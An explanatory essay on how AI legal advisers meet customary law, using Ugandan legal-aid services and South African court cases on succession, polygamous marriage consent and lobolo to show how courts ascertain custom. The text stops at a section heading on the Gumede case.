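# How AI Legal and Family Advice Should Handle Customary Norms

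## What are customary norms, and where does AI meet them?

Customary law is the set of norms that a community treats as binding because its members practise and accept them, not because a legislature enacted them. It deals mainly with marriage, inheritance, land, the standing of chiefs and elders, and the settling of disputes. In South Africa, Uganda and many other countries with a colonial past, people live under both customary law and state law, and often under religious law as well. These systems can differ on questions such as whether a widow keeps the family field, so the answer she gets may depend on whether she asks a magistrate or her husband's brothers.

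People now put such questions to AI systems too, mostly language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Some courts have begun to use AI for research and drafting. An AI may give a widow an answer that nobody in her village will act on if it relies only on statutes, and it may help her in-laws take the field if it treats custom as beyond question.

Alice, a widow with five children in Kitgum District in northern Uganda, faced a similar situation. According to allAfrica's *In Uganda, Legal Aid Supports Widows to Reclaim Their Land* (2026), her husband died in 2008 and his relatives gradually shut her out of the family land. Repeated clan mediation failed, and the dispute led to her children's arrest. She spent about seventeen years between two sets of norms, with no one to explain how they fitted together, before she heard on the radio in 2025 about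 a legal aid project that might help. The account comes from the Spotlight Initiative, which supported that project, so Alice may not be typical.

### Four overlapping terms

Religious law rests on scripture and its interpreters. Indigenous law is the law of a people who governed themselves before a colonial or settler state arrived, and who often claim the authority to continue. Much of it is customary, but the claim to self-government distinguishes it from other customs, such as a village's inheritance rules, which need not involve such a claim.

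Personal law is family and inheritance law that applies to people because of their religion or community, not where they live. Its content may be religious or customary, but it usually applies as state law, adopted by the legislature or the courts. The best-known example is India's separate family laws for Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis.

| Body of norms | Where the norms come from | Who can speak for them | How an outsider establishes a rule |
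|---|---|---|---|
| Customary law | Practice that members accept as binding | Elders, chiefs and family heads, but also ordinary members, who may disagree with them | By asking people and watching what they do; by reading records, with caution |
| Religious law | Scripture and its interpretation | Scholars, clergy, religious tribunals | By reading the texts and learning which interpretation the community follows |
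| Personal law | Religious or customary norms inside state law | Legislatures and state courts, sometimes alongside religious bodies | From statutes and judgments, plus evidence of which community a person belongs to |
| Indigenous law | A people's own practice and teaching, and in some places its written codes | That people's elders, governing bodies and courts | By asking those bodies, and from the codes where they exist |

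Customary law has been particularly hard to prove in court. South Africa's Chief Justice, Maya (2025), recalled in the lecture *31 Years of Law Reform in South Africa* that colonial courts treated customary law like foreign law, which a party had to prove afresh in each case. Judges could also decline to apply it, and results depended heavily on the attitudes of individual judges, many of whom understood little about customary law. It also differed from community to community. The constitutional order that began in 1994 recognised customary law alongside the common law and made both subject to the constitution, but judges still have to find out what the custom is.

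### Recognition by the state, and custom without it

Legal pluralism means that two or more bodies of law or binding norms apply to the same people. In *Legal Pluralism* (1988), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry pointed out that almost every society is legally plural if the definition is broad enough, because factories, universities and families also make and enforce rules.

The legal scholar John Griffiths made the idea more useful by distinguishing weak from strong legal pluralism in "What Is Legal Pluralism?" (*Journal of Legal Pluralism and Unofficial Law*, 1986). He was arguing against legal centralism, the belief that law is only the state's law, is the same for everyone, and is administered by a single set of state institutions.

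In weak pluralism, the state itself applies different bodies of law to different groups. The sociologist Ido Shahar (2008) illustrates this in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them* with Griffiths's view of the Ottoman millet system, in which the empire had a separate communal court for each religious community it recognised. The legal scholar Gordon Woodman gives the modern example of a state whose marriage law contains one set of rules from Islamic law, several from the customs of different ethnic groups, and another from English law.

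In strong pluralism, other norms operate alongside state law and do not depend on it to exist. Griffiths's example was the New York garment trade, which the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore had studied. Contractors, middlemen and the union worked under the general law and contracts, but also under unwritten customs and expectations that no legislature had made.

Merry, following Griffiths, names several questions that a state must settle under weak pluralism: when a group's law applies to a dispute, who belongs to the group, how a person can move from one law to another, and what happens when the parties come from different groups. Membership alone could be a grievance, as it was for educated Africans under colonial rule, who resented courts that judged them by African law when they wanted European law. An AI system can look for the answers in statutes and judgments, but under strong pluralism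 there may be no such answers to look up.

Scholars have disputed the distinction. Griffiths thought only strong pluralism was a social fact, and that weak pluralism was an arrangement within legal doctrine. Woodman replied that state law is also a social fact, at least where officials make it effective, and preferred to keep both categories. Brian Tamanaha, a legal theorist, objected that if "law" is not limited to state law, nothing excludes etiquette and table manners. He later softened his opposition to the pluralists. Shahar thinks Griffiths and Tamanaha both separated state and society too sharply, and would pay more attention to litigants, who move between courts as it suits them.

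Tamanaha's objection matters less for someone who needs advice than it does for theory. A widow whose in-laws keep her off the land has to deal with the norm they are acting on, whether or not it should be called law. Shahar's point is more relevant to her, because she may go to the clan first and the magistrate afterwards, and what she says or accepts in one place can affect her chances in the other. The two kinds of pluralism can also exist in the same household. A state may recognise a customary marriage while the families go on following rules about it that no court has endorsed.

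### Living and official customary law

A state can change a custom by recognising it. Living customary law is custom as the community practises it now, while official customary law is custom as recorded in codes, textbooks and court decisions. In many countries, this recording began under colonial rule. The idea of living law goes back to the jurist Eugen Ehrlich, who used the term for rules that emerge from the internal practices of associations.

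Merry describes Francis Snyder's study of rice farmers in the Casamance region of Senegal and the changing position of their rain priest. French officials could not learn the farmers' norms directly, so they relied on Senegalese intermediaries who knew European languages and ways. The officials accepted the versions that best fitted European ideas of land ownership, and the result was called customary law. Snyder argued that it was a new form of law that the colonial state had helped to create.

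Colonial rulers also filtered custom openly. The British and the French applied it only where they judged that it was not "repugnant to natural justice, equity, and good conscience".

Some written records of custom are accurate, and what an elder says today may not be the true custom, because elders have interests too, as the intermediaries in Senegal did. But a language model learns from text, and official customary law is the part of custom that exists as text. Unless its designers intervene, a model will probably reproduce the recorded version, and fluently enough that a user has no reason to suspect there is another.

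### Adviser, assistant, adjudicator

An AI can have three roles in a customary dispute. As an adviser, it informs a person, who then decides what to do. As an assistant, it helps a judge, mediator or elder, who remains responsible for the outcome. As an adjudicator, it issues a decision that binds the parties.

Courts already use AI as an assistant. At the launch of a WhatsApp-based legal research tool for lawyers, Justice Geoffrey Kiryabwire of Uganda's Court of Appeal said that the judiciary had introduced its own AI tools, including a judgment-writing tool, upgraded research platforms and software that transcribes hearings live (Kabahumuza, 2026, *Lawyers get WhatsApp-based AI legal research tool*).

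Suppose an AI states that local custom gives a widow no claim to her late husband's land, when the local elders let widows stay and farm it. If the AI is advising the widow, she may give up before anyone hears her case. She can ask someone else, which gives her some protection, but no one reviews the AI's answer, and the next widow who asks may well get the same one.

If the AI is assisting someone, that person may catch its mistake. If they don't, the mistake carries the authority of a judge or an elder, and the widow may never learn that it came from an AI. Later judges may also cite a court's mistaken ruling as evidence of the custom, and the error could then become part of official customary law.

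An adjudicator's mistake takes effect at once. The widow loses the land unless she can appeal, and an appeal needs money, time and somewhere to take it. An adjudicator also eventually has to find for one side, whereas an adviser can say that the custom is uncertain, set out both possibilities and suggest whom to ask.

Ignoring custom can also do harm. If the adviser tells the widow only that statute protects her, she may confront her in-laws with a right she cannot afford to enforce, and lose the goodwill she relies on to feed her children.

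### Winnie, and how many people ask

One reason people turn to remote advice is that courts can be far away. Residents of Nabilatuk, in north-eastern Uganda, often travel more than 50 kilometres to reach a court, and complainants also pay to transport suspects and witnesses, according to allAfrica's *For Nabilatuk Residents, Justice Is 50 Kilometres Away* (2026). A renovated magistrate's court in their own district is largely unused.

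BarefootLaw, a Ugandan non-profit, tries to fill such gaps. Gerald Abila founded it in 2012, while a law student, and began by sending legal information by text message. In 2019, according to The Round Table, a journal of Commonwealth affairs, it launched Winnie, an "AI lawyer", to help with the hundred or so queries it received each day. It works largely on conflicts over land, domestic violence and children, and on commercial law. Its lawyers do not represent people in court.

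Accounts of what Winnie does vary. The World Economic Forum's *BarefootLaw* profile describes a full-time team of attorneys with Winnie in support. Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing response times to citizen legal questions across Africa* describes a machine-learning project for BarefootLaw that fits this account. Paralegals or assistant lawyers sorted each request and drafted a reply, which head lawyers checked before it was sent. The new software would suggest replies for the drafters to work from. Rights CoLab, by contrast, describes remote clinics with a video link to headquarters, which Winnie manages automatically. In *A Bridge or Substitute for Justice* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, Abila turns his computer around during a video call to show Winnie, and behind him is a desk with a tablet and a corded phone.

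BarefootLaw's own prize application, MIT Solve's *BarefootLaw*, describes how the organisation trains community leaders as mediators and gives them devices with Winnie installed, through which they can reach its legal team. Winnie therefore assists mediators as well as individuals, and the neighbours quite possibly expect a mediator to know the custom. BarefootLaw writes of bringing people "the law", in the singular, but it is harder to say what a mediator should do when that law conflicts with the clan's norms.

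Devex's *19 local organizations to watch* (2024) says Winnie can cut the average reply time from 72 hours to 24, but The Round Table gives 24 hours as something the organisation hoped for, so it is safer to read it as a target. Devex also reports that BarefootLaw has served more than a million people since 2012 and handled over 10,000 legal problems in 2023, and that 17,858 people had their problems resolved after getting its support. "Served" includes many people who only read or heard general information, so the gap between the million and the 17,858 is not a failure rate. As of 2021, according to Okello (2023) in *Rural Women's Legal Empowerment through Digital Technology*, BarefootLaw had reached 89,000 people directly, by phone, text or in person, compared with 560,000 followers of its online content.

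Okello, who works for BarefootLaw, held group discussions with rural women around Gulu, in the north. Many said that digital services had helped them prepare their evidence and judge whether a problem had a legal solution. Illiteracy, poverty, the lack of a phone and unequal power kept others away, and some women doubted that the services would help much while the courts remained corrupt. In BarefootLaw's early years only 6% of its users were women, according to Stories of Purpose The Hague's *BarefootLaw celebrates ten years of Legal Innovation*, and the organisation later put solar-powered shipping containers with a direct line to its lawyers into villages. Such a service may have the most trouble reaching the people whom a bad account of custom could harm most.

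South Africa has a commercial counterpart in My AI Lawyer, which began on WhatsApp in 2023. *My AI Lawyer broadens access to legal services* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, the service answered more than 150,000 legal questions that year and assisted more than 30,000 users, mainly on labour, civil and family matters. These numbers are three years old and cover only one product. They leave out everyone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce or a dead father's land, a group that could easily be larger. The figures therefore show that people use AI for legal help on some scale, but not how common this is in any population.

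### What the norm is, what it weighs, and who may apply it

Any AI advising on Alice's dispute would have to find out what the norm is, which lawyers call ascertainment. Her in-laws may describe the clan's custom one way, other widows another way, and a colonial-era handbook a third way. If the AI has seen any of these versions, it is probably the handbook's.

Even if the AI gets the custom right, and the custom does favour the husband's family, it still has to decide how much weight the norm deserves against Alice's right to equal treatment and the value she may place on remaining part of the clan. Enforcing the written rules uniformly does not resolve this. *AI, Legal Pluralism, and Property Governance* (2025) warns that enforcement algorithms that don't account for local "rules-in-use" are likely to increase conflict and injustice. The article is exploratory, and its cases, such as traffic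 cameras in India and mortgage fraud detection in the United States, differ considerably from disputes over family land. It also leaves open what to do when the local rule is unjust.

An answer can be correct and fair and still lack authority. A family meeting, a council of elders, a religious tribunal and a magistrate's court are all forums (bodies that hear disputes), and each may claim the right to hear Alice's case. Her in-laws might accept a ruling from an elder that they would ignore from a magistrate, and nobody in Kitgum has yet agreed to accept one from an AI.

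## How do South African courts find out what a custom is?

South African judges have to find out what the custom is in disputes like Alice's, and their reasons are public. The reasons in a handful of cases since 2008 show whom the judges asked, whose account they preferred, and what they did when witnesses disagreed.

### The constitution and a rule of evidence

Section 211(3) of the 1996 constitution requires courts to apply customary law when it is applicable, subject to the constitution and to any legislation that deals specifically with customary law. A judge can no longer set custom aside because it seems strange. When a court develops customary law, meaning that it changes a customary rule to comply with the constitution, section 39(2) requires it to promote the "spirit, purport and objects" of the Bill of Rights.

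Both sections assume that the court knows what the custom is. *Sailing between Scylla and Charybdis* (Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen, 2014) quotes Deputy Chief Justice Langa's remark in Bhe, an inheritance case, that determining the content of living customary law and testing it against the Bill of Rights was more difficult than accepting the idea of it.

The main rule of evidence, section 1(1) of the Law of Evidence Amendment Act 45 of 1988, is older than the constitution. It allows a court to take judicial notice of customary law, which means accepting a rule without hearing evidence of it. The court may do this only if it can ascertain the rule "readily and with sufficient certainty". The parties can still bring their own evidence. Judicial notice eased the burden of proof that Chief Justice Maya described.

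Critics object that the Act covers custom and the law of foreign states in the same sentence, and so still treats the law of millions of South Africans as if it came from abroad. The condition also favours customs that someone has written down, because a judge can ascertain these most readily, and the written version is often the official one. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen add that civil courts tend to view custom through legal concepts foreign to it.

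### Shilubana: a community changes its own rule

Hosi Fofoza Nwamitwa, chief of the Valoyi community in Limpopo, died in 1968, leaving a daughter, Ms Shilubana, but no son. Corruption Watch's *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2022) discusses her later claim. Valoyi custom at the time did not allow a woman to become Hosi, and Fofoza's brother Richard succeeded him. In 1996 and 1997, while Richard was still chief, the royal family and the traditional authorities resolved that Shilubana should succeed him. They reasoned that under the new constitution a daughter was equal to a son.

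Richard died in 2001, and his son claimed the position. The son obtained a court order that stopped Shilubana's inauguration, which the provincial government had arranged for 29 November 2002. According to the appeal judgment published by LesothoLII, he stated in his affidavit that the custom of the wider Tsonga-Shangaan group barred women. He also pointed out that Shilubana was 28 when her father died and had taken part in choosing Richard without making a claim herself.

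The High Court and the Supreme Court of Appeal both found for the son. The legal blog Constitutionally Speaking criticises them for looking only at long-held tradition and ignoring the community's right to change its law. In 2008 the Constitutional Court unanimously reversed them. It held that a court deciding what a customary rule is should consider the community's past practice as one factor among several. The court must also respect the community's right to change its own law, and give effect to a change that has taken place. It has to weigh this against legal certainty, rights people have already acquired, and the protection of constitutional rights.

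The Court also declined to apply an older test, from a 1921 dispute between fishermen, which recognised a custom only if people had observed it uniformly for a long time. No recent change could pass that test. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen cite two scholars, Bekker and Koyana, who still prefer something close to it. They would look for a fixed line of behaviour that a more or less constant group has followed for a certain period and commonly believes to be obligatory. Their test helps courts avoid mistaking one family's habit for law, but Shilubana would have failed it because the Valoyi had never had a woman as Hosi.

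The case therefore depended on who could speak for the Valoyi. The son could cite what the community had always done, while Shilubana could cite what its leaders had recently decided. An adviser who knew only about the 1968 succession would have told the Valoyi that no woman could lead them, years after their own authorities had resolved otherwise. Those authorities had passed formal resolutions, which made the change easier to prove. When families gradually begin to let widows stay on the land, nobody records the change, and a court has to rely on witnesses.

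### Mayelane: two wives and one husband

The leading case on such witnesses is the Constitutional Court's Mayelane v Ngwenyama, reported as *MM v MN and Another* (2013). Modjadji Mayelane said she had married Hlengani Dyson Moyana under Tsonga custom on 1 January 1984. They had three children and never registered the marriage, but a customary marriage is valid without registration. Moyana died on 28 February 2009. When Mayelane went to register her marriage, she learned that another woman, Mphephu Ngwenyama, said she had married him on 26 January 2008. Each woman disputed the other's marriage, and the outcome would affect who inherited from him.

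Mayelane challenged the second marriage on two grounds. She argued that Tsonga custom required her consent, which her husband, Moyana, had never sought. She also relied on section 7(6) of the Recognition of Customary Marriages Act of 1998, which requires a husband who wants another wife to ask a court to approve a contract about the family's property. Moyana had not done so.

The High Court declared the second marriage void because of section 7(6). The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld both marriages, holding that the section concerned only property. The second marriage would be out of community of property, meaning the spouses would not share a joint estate. The Constitutional Court later endorsed this reading of the section, and Maithufi (2013) regards the point as settled. But neither lower court had decided what Tsonga custom required.

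The Constitutional Court had to determine what the custom required, because section 3(1)(b) of the same Act requires the parties to negotiate and enter into, or celebrate, a customary marriage in accordance with customary law. Before the hearing in November 2012, the Court directed the parties to address whether Tsonga custom required the first wife's consent.

At that stage there was little evidence. Mayelane had stated under oath that the custom required consent, and her husband's brother supported her. Ngwenyama had not denied this, but she had denied that Mayelane was ever married to Moyana. She also said that lobolo, the bridewealth a groom's family gives the bride's, had been negotiated for her own marriage. Mayelane argued that her unanswered statement was enough.

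One party's silence might have settled the matter in an ordinary civil case, but not here, because the majority treated the content of a custom as a question of law. This seems right, since the answer would affect other Tsonga wives who had no part in the case. Ngwenyama and the three organisations that joined as friends of the court all thought the evidence too thin. Two of the organisations, the Commission for Gender Equality and the Rural Women's Movement, wanted the case to go back to the High Court. The Constitutional Court preferred to decide the case itself and called for further evidence.

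### Nine witnesses

The new evidence came as affidavits. The table follows the account in Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen.

| Witness | Position | What the witness said about the first wife |
|---|---|---|
| Hosi Bungeni | Traditional leader in a polygamous marriage | The second marriage needs her consent to be valid, but without it the children are still legitimate and inheritance is unaffected |
| Mrs Rikhotso | Woman in a polygamous marriage | The same |
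| Mr Shirinda | Man in a polygamous marriage | Her consent is necessary, but elders will press her if she has no good reason to refuse |
| Acting Headman Sithole | Traditional leader | She should always agree; if she refuses unreasonably she goes to her parents' home to reconsider, and if she still refuses the husband may marry anyway or divorce her |
| Dr Shilubane | Member of a commission on traditional leadership disputes | The husband must inform her, but may go ahead over her objection if his family supports him; without their support the second woman is a concubine |
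| Mr Mayimele | Adviser to traditional leaders | The husband decides; she usually has a part only if her daughter's lobolo pays for the new wife |
| Headman Maluleke | Traditional leader | Her consent is unnecessary, and she will probably know anyway because lobolo negotiations are open |
| Prof Boonzaaier | Anthropologist | The marriage is valid without informing her or obtaining her consent |
| Dr Mhlaba | Law academic | If she refuses, the families try to resolve the matter; the effect on validity is uncertain |

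The majority did not think these accounts as contradictory as they look. It combined them into a description of Tsonga practice with eight parts:

1. Men may choose to take further wives, although most no longer do.
2. A man who decides to do so must inform his first wife.
3. People expect her to agree and to help with the arrangements.
4. Her agreement promotes harmony among everyone concerned.
5. If she refuses, others try to persuade her.
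6. If persuasion fails, the two families step in.
7. Their efforts may end in divorce.
8. If the husband never informed her, the community does not recognise the second marriage, but the children of it are still legitimate.

Mayelane had known nothing about the second marriage, so the last point decided the case against Ngwenyama.

Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen think the evidence did not support this finding. They count four witnesses who said the first wife's consent was necessary, four who said it was not, and one who was uncertain, though they accept that a court should not settle custom by counting. However, their count concerns consent, while the eighth point concerns a husband who tells his wife nothing, and on that point the majority had more support. A wife cannot consent to a marriage she does not know about, so the witnesses who required consent also supported a duty to inform. It is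 doubtful that Sithole required consent, since on his account the husband could eventually go ahead without it, but the procedure he described could hardly begin unless the wife knew. Shilubane agreed with the eighth point where the husband's relatives did not back him. The evidence of Mayimele, Maluleke and Boonzaaier still counts against the finding, so it is defensible but far from certain.

Their other criticism is harder to answer. Even if Tsonga husbands usually inform their first wives, this may only be good manners. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen compare it to a Western suitor asking a father for his daughter's hand, which is common but has no effect on whether the couple are married. Maluleke said in a further affidavit that a husband informs his first wife so that the new one does not come as a surprise, and that he will go ahead whatever she answers. Because these witnesses gave their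 evidence in affidavits, they could not be questioned as they would be in court, and nobody asked them what exactly would follow if a husband broke the rule.

An earlier case, Mabena v Letsoalo (1998), shows how easily a court can treat one family's conduct as a rule of custom. A groom had negotiated lobolo with the bride's mother, although the accepted rule required a male guardian to negotiate. The court found that living custom allowed this. The customary-law scholar T. W. Bennett objected that the court had virtually no evidence of such a rule. The mother might have negotiated because she was strong-willed, or because the men of the family were away at work.

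It also mattered which witnesses the judges believed. All three witnesses in polygamous marriages said that consent was necessary. Most of those who doubted that informing the wife was a legal requirement were leaders or experts, and Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen suggest that the Court could have given them more weight because custom is part of their work. But a headman who enforces the rules may see the husband's side more often than the wife's, and Mrs Rikhotso is the only one of the nine witnesses whom the article identifies as a woman. Three people are too few to show what Tsonga spouses in general believe, but a court that had asked only the recognised authorities would have heard a different account of the custom.

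### From informing the first wife to obtaining her consent

The majority could have stopped after finding the second marriage invalid, but it went on to hold that a duty merely to inform the first wife would not satisfy the constitution. *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another* (Dafel, 2013) quotes its reasons. On equality, the judges held that a wife could not be her husband's equal if he could bring a new partner into their home without her agreement. She would also be unable to protect her property or make informed decisions about her sexual and reproductive health. On dignity, they reasoned that people have a right to make the important choices in their own lives, and that the right is stronger the more important the choice.

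The majority therefore developed Tsonga customary law, "to the extent that it does not yet do so", to require the first wife's consent. That wording left open whether some Tsonga communities already had the rule. The new requirement applied only to marriages after the judgment, because women who had married without knowing about it might otherwise lose their status as wives.

Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen ask why Ngwenyama did not deserve the same protection. The majority's answer depends on its factual finding that the custom already included the duty to inform under which she lost. Anyone who doubts that finding will doubt the result. She may have married in good faith, and she lost her standing because her husband failed in that duty. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen also point out that the judges left other questions open, such as whether a second wife must consent to a third.

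Four of the ten judges agreed with the outcome but disagreed with how the majority reached it. Justice Zondo held that Mayelane's evidence in the High Court was enough to show that Tsonga custom already required consent. Justice Jafta, with Chief Justice Mogoeng and Justice Nkabinde, also found enough evidence in her favour and saw no need to develop the law. According to the official summary, the South African Government's *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another* (2013), Justice Jafta thought courts should do so of their own accord only in exceptional circumstances.

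The concurring judges found in Tsonga custom a rule that the majority attributed to the constitution. Their approach would have been harsher on other families, though it may look more respectful of custom. If Tsonga law had always required consent, then every earlier second marriage without it was also invalid, and the Court could not have protected those wives simply by making a new rule for the future. The concurrences also relied heavily on the sworn statements of Mayelane and her brother-in-law, which are limited evidence of the law of a whole people.

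In Mayelane, the Commission for Gender Equality and the rural women's organisation argued for women's rights by starting from living customary law, which they wanted courts to develop only where necessary. Spies contrasts this strategy with that of the Women's Legal Centre in Gumede, which relied directly on equality and dignity.

### Does the finding travel?

The Court ordered that a summary of the judgment be sent to the Houses of Traditional Leaders (Davis 2013, *ConCourt*) and to the Minister of Home Affairs. People who marry by custom are unlikely to read the law reports. The majority said it could not determine the position in customary systems other than Tsonga custom. But one passage of the judgment refers to customary marriages in general, and scholars disagree about how widely the order applies.

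In a later High Court case, two women, NRM and FN, each claimed to be the widow of the same man. FN said that she had not known about his earlier marriage to NRM and that it had in any case broken down. GroundUp's *Court annuls man's second marriage because his first wife did not consent* reports that she also argued that Swati and Bapedi custom did not require a first wife's consent, and asked the court to let both women share the estate equally. Judge Ratshibvumo annulled FN's marriage. According to the legal blog Family Laws, he relied on the evidence in Mayelane and did not set out the Swati or Bapedi rule afresh.

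The result may still be right, because a wife's constitutional claim to equality does not depend on which community she belongs to. That claim is a reason to develop Swati or Bapedi custom, but Tsonga witnesses cannot show what either custom is. An AI could easily generalise in the same way, because the eight-part description is clear, authoritative and easy to find. It may well offer that description to a Swati widow as "African customary law".

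### The handing over of the bride

Courts face a different problem when everyone agrees that a custom exists but the family did not follow every step. In many South African communities, paying lobolo does not complete a marriage. The groom's family must also receive the bride, whose relatives traditionally hand her over at a ceremony. Sibisi (2021) explains that this is part of a longer process of integrating her into her new family, and that the process differs between ethnic groups. In Moropane v Southon (2014), the Supreme Court of Appeal called the handing over indispensable.

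Five years later the same court, the Supreme Court of Appeal, took a more relaxed view in *Mbungela & another v Mkabi & others* (2019). Madala Mkabi said that he had been the customary husband of Ntombi Mbungela, whose family had never handed her over to his. Nobody questioned the marriage until she died (Ratshitanga 2020, *Mbungela & another v Mkabi & others*). The court upheld the marriage, reasoning that customary law is flexible, pragmatic and keeps changing, so the handing-over ceremony is not necessarily a key determinant of a valid marriage. The headnote on LawLibrary records that the parties may waive it. A lawyer who relied on Moropane might have given Mkabi a checklist of required ceremonies and wrongly concluded that he had not been married.

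The Supreme Court of Appeal's *Tsambo v Sengadi* (2020) concerned the rapper Jabulani Tsambo, known as HHP. Radebe describes how Tsambo's family and Lerato Sengadi's family met on 28 February 2016 and celebrated what they took to be a customary marriage. The Tsambos welcomed her as a bride, which her own family understood as the handing over. After the rapper's death, his father denied that the process had been completed. The court looked at what Tsambo's relatives had done and said on the day. According to Sowetan's *Celebrations for Lerato Sengadi as Supreme Court of Appeal rules in her favour* (2020), the court found that the clearest sign of her acceptance was the words they had used to formally introduce her.

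The court needed a reliable account of one gathering more than it needed nine people to describe a general rule, as they had in Mayelane. It also had reason to be careful about who gave that account. Mayelane, Mkabi, Sengadi and NRM all reached court after a spouse had died, when the person who knew most could no longer testify and the survivors had an estate to divide. By then, a father who had welcomed a daughter-in-law at a party might remember the occasion differently.

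Acceptance by relatives has limits as evidence, though. Family Laws reports that at the funeral of NRM's husband, FN was the chief mourner and the obituary named her as the surviving spouse, while NRM watched from the edge of the proceedings. FN still lost because, unlike Sengadi and Mkabi, she faced a rival wife whose rights were at stake.

The flexible approach has critics too. Sibisi argues that these decisions indirectly make paying lobolo enough for a marriage, although it is generally agreed that it is not. If that happens, relatives will find it harder to deny that a surviving spouse was married, but courts may also treat couples who have paid lobolo as married when they think they are still on the way to marriage. Radebe worries that courts will distort African customs when they try to establish whether a marriage took place, and thinks that proving one remains extremely difficult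 for women.

In Sengadi's case, the High Court had declared the rule about handing over the bride unconstitutional. Osman and colleagues (2025) describe this as the first time a high court had declared a rule of customary law unconstitutional. The Supreme Court of Appeal could recognise Sengadi's marriage on narrower grounds, by finding that the Tsambos had accepted her. For that, it only had to decide what one family had done on one day in February, which witnesses had seen.

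## What did South Africa do when custom conflicted with equality?

In Sengadi's case the Supreme Court of Appeal did not have to decide the constitutional question, but the Constitutional Court has often had to. Some customary rules, as officials applied them, gave a dead man's home to his father and nothing to his daughters, or made a husband the owner of everything a couple had. The judges usually agreed that such rules were unequal but disagreed about what should happen to the custom afterwards.

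In Mayelane, the majority added a requirement to Tsonga custom and left the rest unchanged. In other cases, the Court has replaced a custom with a statute, struck down its written version, or kept the customary marriage and extended statutory protection to it.

### Bhe: a statute in place of the custom

Nontupheko Bhe, a domestic worker, lived with Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter, in an informal shelter in Khayelitsha, Cape Town. They had two daughters. Mgolombane used state housing subsidies to buy the plot and some building materials, but died without a will in October 2002, before he could build the house. As the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004) recounts, the magistrate made Mgolombane's father the sole heir. The father, who lived in the Eastern Cape, meant to sell the property to pay for the funeral.

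The magistrate had applied male primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. If there is no male descendant, the estate goes to the dead man's father, then to relatives through the male line. The Court heard the case together with that of Charlotte Shibi, whose unmarried and childless brother had died in 1995. A magistrate put a male cousin in charge of the estate, and relatives, including the cousin's mother, complained that he was misappropriating the money. The remaining R11,468.02 went to another male cousin.

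Both magistrates acted under section 23 of the Black Administration Act of 1927, which imposed "Black law and custom" on Africans because of their race. Every judge agreed that the section had to be struck down. But without it the customary rule of primogeniture would still have applied, and the Bhe daughters would still have inherited nothing, so the Court also had to decide whether that rule was constitutional.

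Deputy Chief Justice Langa, for the majority, began with the rule's original purpose. The heir took the family head's place, managed property that belonged to the whole family, and had to support everyone who depended on it. By 2004 many heirs took the property without the duties. Widows stayed on at the homestead only if the heir tolerated them, and most were too poor to sue him for support. The rule therefore violated women's rights to equality and dignity, and it discriminated unfairly against children born outside marriage. Langa limited this finding to the inheritance of property and left open whether men could have priority as chiefs, which became the issue in Shilubana.

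The majority declined to develop the custom because it had too little evidence of what families actually did, and it feared that case-by-case development would be slow and uneven while magistrates kept applying the textbook rule. The Court had invited the National House of Traditional Leaders to comment but received no response. It put customary estates under the Intestate Succession Act of 1987, the general law for people who die without a will, which favours spouses and children. The two Bhe daughters inherited in equal shares. The Court backdated the change to 27 April 1994 but protected heirs who had already received property without knowing that anyone was challenging the rule.

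The 1987 Act assumed that a man left only one widow, so the Court wrote a formula for several. The estate is divided by the number of children plus the number of widows, which gives a child's share. Each widow receives that share or a minimum amount fixed by the Minister of Justice, whichever is larger. If the estate cannot cover the minimum for every widow, the widows split it equally. Suppose a man leaves two widows and four children, and the minimum is R250,000:

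| Estate | Child's share under the formula | Each widow receives | Each child receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3,000,000 | R500,000 | R500,000 | R500,000 |
| R600,000 | R100,000 | R250,000 | R25,000 |
| R400,000 | R66,667 | R200,000 | Nothing |

In a poor family, then, the widows take most or all of the estate, where the old rule gave them none of it.

Langa still left some room for custom. All the interested relatives may agree to divide the estate differently, for example by giving the house to one of two widows, as long as the children do not lose by it. Officials must check that the agreement is genuine and that stronger relatives have not exploited weaker ones.

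### Ngcobo's alternative

Justice Ngcobo agreed that excluding women was unconstitutional, but he would have kept the rule and removed the word "male" from it, so that an eldest daughter could succeed. He saw no unfairness in preferring the eldest child, since a family needs to know quickly who is responsible for its dependants, and relatives can remove an heir who neglects those dependants.

He also answered the majority's concern about lack of evidence. A court needs evidence of what people now do if it is developing a custom because their lives have changed, but not if it is doing so because the custom conflicts with the Bill of Rights, as in Bhe. In that case, it only has to compare the rule with the right. This is a convincing reason why a court can find a rule unconstitutional without hearing witnesses, but a less convincing basis for writing the new rule. "The eldest child succeeds"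 might not match any community's practice, and the Court would then have added another piece of official custom.

His practical objections to the majority's solution have lasted better. He argued that many people would go on observing the rule after the Court had struck it down, and that the 1987 Act assumes a nuclear family. In Ngcobo's example, both parents die and leave a house and several children, some of them small. One or two of the older children demand their shares in money, nobody can buy them out, and the house has to be sold. The younger children lose their home, and none of the heirs has a duty to shelter them. He would have let customary law and the Act both apply until Parliament legislated, with courts settling disputes over which to use by considering fairness and the needs of children and other dependants.

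However, Ngcobo's remedy would have done little for widows. He pointed out that the two cases concerned daughters and a sister. A widow is not her husband's descendant, so removing "male" does not make her an heir, and she would have had to persuade someone that fairness required applying the Act in her case. The majority gave her a share without her having to argue for it. The majority's remedy is probably more useful for a woman in Alice's position, while Ngcobo's suits a family whose only asset is a house that many of them live in.

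Langa had called his order an interim measure. Parliament made the approach permanent in 2009 by passing the South African Government's *Reform of Customary Law of Succession and Regulation of Related Matters Act*. The Act, in force since 20 September 2010, applies the general rules of intestate succession to people who live under customary law. It still borrows from custom. In the Government Gazette's text, a "descendant" includes a child whom the dead person had accepted as his or her own under customary law. The Department of Justice and Constitutional Development's text also allows a wife to leave by will any property allotted to her or her house under customary law.

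Osman (2023), in *The Reform of Customary Law of Succession Act in contemporary South Africa*, argues that the customary law of succession was once flexible and put the family's well-being first, and that colonial and apartheid governments distorted it into a law about individuals inheriting property. If that history is right, the Act corrected who inherits but kept the focus on individual inheritance.

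### Gumede: striking out a written code

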